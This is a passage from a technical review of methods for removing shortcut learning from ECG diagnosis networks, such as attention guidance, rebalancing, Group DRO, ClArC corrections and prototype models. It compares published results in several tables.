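The network located abnormalities better than the rules used to train it, and its diagnoses were about as accurate as before. That is a good result for a tool meant to show physicians where to look, but it is weaker evidence that the network now bases its diagnoses on different features, because attention can shift without changing the decision.

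A deletion test gives some reason to doubt that the attention map is faithful. If it were, performance should have collapsed when the researchers removed the most attended parts of the ECG. IECG still scored 33%, while the other networks in the comparison scored between 12% and 26%. IECG also had the best score (46%) when the researchers started from nothing and added the most attended parts first. Both results make sense if the marked regions are enough for many diagnoses but the network can also use the rest of the recording.

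A network that followed the rules exactly would also learn their mistakes. Their list of abnormalities omits irregular RR intervals, so for atrial fibrillation (AF) they can mark the missing P waves but not the irregular rhythm. They flag ST elevation above 0.05 mV in leads V2 and V3, although the current international criteria for infarction require at least 0.15 mV there. The lookup in the third stage found matching criteria for only 20% of the diagnostic entries in the training data. For the rest, the program relies on keywords. The keyword "infarction" selects the ST segment and T wave but not the Q waves of an old infarction.

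### The right place but the wrong feature

Attention guidance is one version of a more general method, which penalises relevance outside a permitted region:

L = L_class + λ Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*R*ᵢ²

Here L_class is the usual classification loss and *R*ᵢ is the relevance of voltage *i*. The mask *m*ᵢ is 1 outside the permitted region and 0 inside it, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the best-known version, Right for the Right Reasons, *R*ᵢ is the gradient of the logarithm of the network's output.

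The penalty is zero for anything the network does inside the permitted region. For AF, that region has to include the QRS complexes, because the network needs them to measure the rhythm. A network that measures the width of the complexes therefore avoids the penalty just as well as one that measures the intervals between them. If the developer excludes the complexes, the network loses a valid sign of AF. No choice of region separates the two features, because both are in the same part of the signal.

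IECG has this problem even for first-degree AV block, whose sign lies before the QRS complex. A patch counts as marked if any part of it lies in a flagged interval, so the patch where the PR interval ends also contains, on average, the first 50 ms of the QRS complex, about half its normal duration. The program also merges the marks for all of a patient's diagnoses into a single map. In a patient with both first-degree AV block and left bundle branch block, the network may attend to the whole QRS complex and use it for either diagnosis.

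A gradient penalty can also miss a shortcut outside the permitted region. When the output is a probability *p*, the gradient of its logarithm contains the factor 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.99 the squared penalty is 2,500 times smaller than at *p* = 0.5, all else being equal, so the penalty is weakest when a shortcut produces a highly confident prediction.

### Giving conflict cases more weight

Changing the data avoids the question of location. Suppose a network is trained on the invented set of 1,000 ECGs used earlier to illustrate conflict cases. The set has 90 ECGs with AF and an irregular rhythm, 10 with AF and a regular rhythm, 45 with an irregular rhythm but no AF, and 855 with neither. A developer can weight the ECGs so that all four groups count equally. Each ECG with AF and a regular rhythm then counts 25 times as much as the average ECG, and each ECG with neither counts 0.29 times as much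 as the average. The weighted accuracy of the rule "irregular means AF" drops from 94.5% to 50%, so the rule no longer helps the network.

This weighting has two drawbacks. The few heavily weighted ECGs dominate training, and by the standard formula for unequal weights, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the 1,000 ECGs provide only about as much information as 119 equally weighted ones. More importantly, an irregular rhythm is a valid sign of AF, and the weighting removes its predictive value on its own. Balancing AF against QRS width, which is not a criterion for AF, would be more sensible and would leave AF's relation to rhythm intact.

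Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them beforehand. It looks for network weights θ that minimise the average loss in the worst group:

min_θ max_g (1/*n*_g) Σ_{i in g} L(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

where *n*_g is the number of recordings in group *g*. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once but gives more weight to those with high losses so far. Developers can also add *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, because small groups generalise worse. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.32 for the group of 10 and 0.03 for the group of 855.

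Group DRO fails when the network memorises the small groups, because their training loss is then close to zero and the algorithm does not give them more weight. Delzer and Bender found that most of their uncorrected image networks classified every group perfectly in training, yet several got fewer than 10% of new images right in their worst group. Strong weight decay and early stopping make memorisation harder, but developers must tune both on the few conflict cases they have.

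The benchmark in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) shows how much rebalancing can achieve when the groups are larger. Müller and Berens trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They selected the training images so that sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of cases, then reversed the relationship in one of the test sets. They did the same for retinal scans, with an artificial filter as the shortcut.

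The study compared rebalancing with two methods that change the network's internal representation. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the patient's sex from the representation, and the network learns to make that classifier fail. The other method splits the representation into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them, measured by distance correlation. The table gives AUROCs.

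| Training | Chest X-rays, original test set | Chest X-rays, reversed | Retinal scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

On chest X-rays, almost all of the improvement comes from rebalancing. Rebalancing also raised accuracy on the original test set, but only because the researchers had distorted the training data, so ECG developers should not expect the same gain from an ordinary hospital collection. The benefit also depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. In an experiment with handwritten digits, none of the methods helped much until the two matched in more than 85% of the relevant cases.

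These figures may not apply to ECGs. A patient's sex does not cause fluid around the lungs, so Müller and Berens could remove information about sex from the representation without losing a sign of the disease. A wide QRS complex is partly a shortcut and partly real evidence of a weak left ventricle, so making the representation independent of QRS width would remove the evidence along with the shortcut.

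### Scaling or masking the QRS complex

Developers could also alter the QRS complex in the training ECGs while keeping the labels, so that the network learns not to depend on it. Müller and Berens list masking shortcut regions among the established methods for images. None of the comparisons in this section tests this approach on ECGs, but it would do harm for diagnoses whose criteria depend on the QRS complex.

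Multiplying every QRS complex by a random factor makes its height unreliable. The voltage criterion for left ventricular hypertrophy is a sum of R and S waves above 3.5 mV. A healthy person with a sum of 2.8 mV would exceed this limit after scaling by 1.3, and a patient with 4.2 mV would fall below it after scaling by 0.8. The labels would then contradict the criterion. Scaling all waves in a recording by the same factor causes the same problem without reducing the dominance of the QRS complex, because the ratio between the waves stays the same.

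Masking the QRS complexes does more damage. An ECG with left bundle branch block keeps its label when they are removed, so the network has to learn the diagnosis from the ST segment and T wave. These change in bundle branch block but also in many other conditions, so masking would create a new shortcut. It would also remove the Q waves that indicate old infarctions and, in atrial fibrillation, the R peaks that carry most of the rhythm information.

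The mask can also leak the QRS duration. If a program blanks each complex from start to end, the gap is as long as the complex, and the network can measure it. A gap of fixed length avoids this if it is longer than the widest complex.

A more selective version would replace each QRS complex with a standard one at the same position. This keeps the rhythm and the P waves but removes the information in the width and height of the complex. The altered copies should contribute to the loss only for diagnoses that do not depend on QRS shape, such as AF and first-degree AV block, while the network learns bundle branch block from the original recordings. Still, the standard complex might fit badly with the ST segment that follows it, and the network could learn to recognise altered copies.

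### Correcting a trained network

If developers discover a shortcut only after training, they can try to remove it from the finished network. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested this on PTB-XL with a shortcut they had planted. In half of the ECGs with left ventricular hypertrophy, they replaced the first second of lead II with a constant high value, then trained a network on these data. When every test ECG contained the artefact, the network's accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but its false positive rate for hypertrophy rose from 0% to 43%.

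The artefact was harder to detect than its size suggests. The researchers grouped ECGs by the network's internal relevance scores and looked for outliers. The altered ECGs formed a group, but it was not an outlier because they made up half of the class. A very common shortcut can therefore look like normal behaviour, and reliance on the QRS complex would probably look normal for the same reason. When the researchers looked for outliers among the network's internal units, they did find some that responded to the artefact.

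Pahde and colleagues compared three main corrections. The first was the gradient penalty described above, with a mask over the first second. The other two use a concept vector *v*, the direction in which the artefact changes the activity *a* of a hidden layer. A simple way to obtain it is to subtract the average activity without the artefact from the average with it. The method RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty on the score's sensitivity in that direction:

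L = L_class + λ(∇*S*(*a*) · *v*)²

P-ClArC needs no further training. It shifts the activity of each new ECG along *v* to the average level of clean ECGs.

| Correction | False positives for hypertrophy, all test ECGs altered | Share of relevance on the altered second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0.48 |
| Gradient penalty | 32% | 0.57 |
| RR-ClArC | 9% | 0.26 |
| P-ClArC | 2% | 0.28 |

Accuracy on clean ECGs stayed at 96% throughout, but this is an average over many diagnoses, so accuracy for hypertrophy could have fallen somewhat. With the gradient penalty, false positives fell but the relevance of the artefact rose. The penalty acts on gradients, whereas the researchers measured relevance with another attribution method, and the two need not agree. Anyone who judged this correction by its heat map alone would have concluded that it had made the problem worse.

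This is the most direct ECG evidence that a shortcut can be removed, but a flat block of voltage in one lead is easy to remove because it has no medical meaning, it occurs in a known place, and the researchers knew exactly which recordings contained it. The direction for a wide QRS complex would also include the accompanying ST-segment and T-wave changes, and P-ClArC would suppress that direction for every diagnosis, including bundle branch block. RR-ClArC suits this case better because developers can restrict its penalty to selected diagnoses.

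The image experiments in the same study show that a poorly separated direction can greatly reduce accuracy. P-ClArC lowered one network's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, while a variant that corrects only inputs in which it detects the artefact kept accuracy at 84%. This variant would offer less protection for the QRS complex, because the feature it must detect is also a valid sign in many of the same patients.

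### Five corrections with few conflict cases

Delzer and Bender compared corrections under conditions closer to those of a small medical study. Most of their image sets had 800 training images, with only eight in each of the smallest groups. Their comparison included deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, on a subset with equal numbers from every group. It also included counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters each image until the network changes its prediction. An expert then decides whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data under its original label.

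The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups when the researchers supplied the correct group labels. The first column is the mean of all nine tests, and the other two columns are medical tests. One used tissue images from two hospitals, checked for breast cancer metastases (secondary tumours), and the shortcut was stain colour. The other used ovarian follicles, and the shortcut was size.

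| Correction | Mean of nine tests | Metastases, two rare groups | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 55.3% | 72.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 63.2% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 84.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual distillation did best on average, but its expert was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it reused training images that the network had usually already classified perfectly. In a second metastasis test with only one rare group, reweighting came first with 81.8%, while RR-ClArC and counterfactual distillation brought no improvement.

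Counterfactual distillation could be adapted to ECGs, since generators of realistic ECGs already exist. If a network changed its prediction to AF after a generator altered only the QRS complexes, a cardiologist would reject the new prediction, and the altered ECG would become a new conflict case. The method depends on the generator changing one feature at a time. If it also removed the P waves, the cardiologist would probably accept the diagnosis of AF, and the shortcut would go uncorrected.

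The other four methods need group labels, which researchers often do not have. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by clustering heat maps. This produced usable labels in only five of the nine tests, and in one of those, 20% of the images assigned to a rare group belonged there.

### Models built to be interpretable

Instead of correcting a network, developers can build one whose reasoning is easier to inspect. A prototype network compares each new ECG with stored examples and adds up the similarities:

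*S* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × similarity(*z*, *p*ⱼ)

where *z* is the network's description of the new ECG, *p*ⱼ the description of an example from the training data, and *w*ⱼ its weight for the diagnosis. *ProtoECGNet* (2025) applies this idea to PTB-XL, with separate branches for rhythm, for the shape of waves at particular moments, and for changes spread over the recording. A physician can look at the examples behind a prediction, and a developer can remove an unsuitable one, such as an AF recording with pacemaker spikes.

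The separate branches are promising because they could show whether an AF diagnosis came from rhythm or wave shape. But the network still learns its own measure of similarity between ECGs. A new ECG may resemble a stored AF recording because both have an irregular rhythm, missing P waves or an unusual QRS complex, and seeing the two side by side does not show which of these features the network used.

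A concept bottleneck model avoids this ambiguity by first estimating named features, such as the PR interval and QRS duration, and then using only those for the diagnosis. Developers can remove QRS duration from the AF calculation and keep it for bundle branch block. However, the model can be less accurate because it cannot use signs that nobody has named, as with the five-measurement model that Hughes and colleagues tested to detect a weak left ventricle. Other information can also leak into the diagnosis if the network encodes it in small variations of its estimates.

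### Choosing a remedy

The table compares what each remedy requires developers to know, what the studies above found on ECGs, and how much the remedy reduces accuracy.

| Remedy | Information needed | Evidence on ECGs | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention guidance | Diagnostic criteria, wave boundaries | Better localisation; no test with conflict cases | Almost none on PTB-XL |
| Gradient penalty | Location of the shortcut in each recording | False positives from planted noise fell from 43% to 32% | None measured on ECGs |
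| RR-ClArC | Recordings with and without the shortcut | Fell from 43% to 9% | None measured on ECGs |
| P-ClArC | Recordings with and without the shortcut | Fell from 43% to 2% | None measured on ECGs; severe on some images |
| Rebalancing | Group of each training recording | None; strong on chest X-rays | Likely if the feature is also a valid sign |
| Group DRO | Group of each training and validation recording | None; moderate on images | Likely if the feature is also a valid sign |
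| QRS scaling or masking | Wave boundaries, diagnoses that depend on QRS shape | None | Probably high for bundle branch block, hypertrophy and old infarction |
| Counterfactual distillation | A realistic generator and an expert | None; best average on images | Not measured on ECGs |
| Prototypes or named concepts | Stored examples or a list of features | Prototypes applied to PTB-XL; no test with conflict cases | Varies; can be large with few features |

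Recordings are easier to group for ECGs than for images because standard software already measures QRS duration and the irregularity of the RR intervals. Researchers therefore don't need to cluster heat maps or label each recording by hand. They could train one AF network normally, train others with rebalancing and RR-ClArC directed at QRS width, and compare them all on patients whose QRS width suggests the wrong diagnosis. They should also test the same networks on bundle branch block, because a correction that works for AF may remove a feature needed to detect bundle branch block. These tests are necessary because cleaner heat maps can come with more false alarms, as they did with transfer learning from R peaks.
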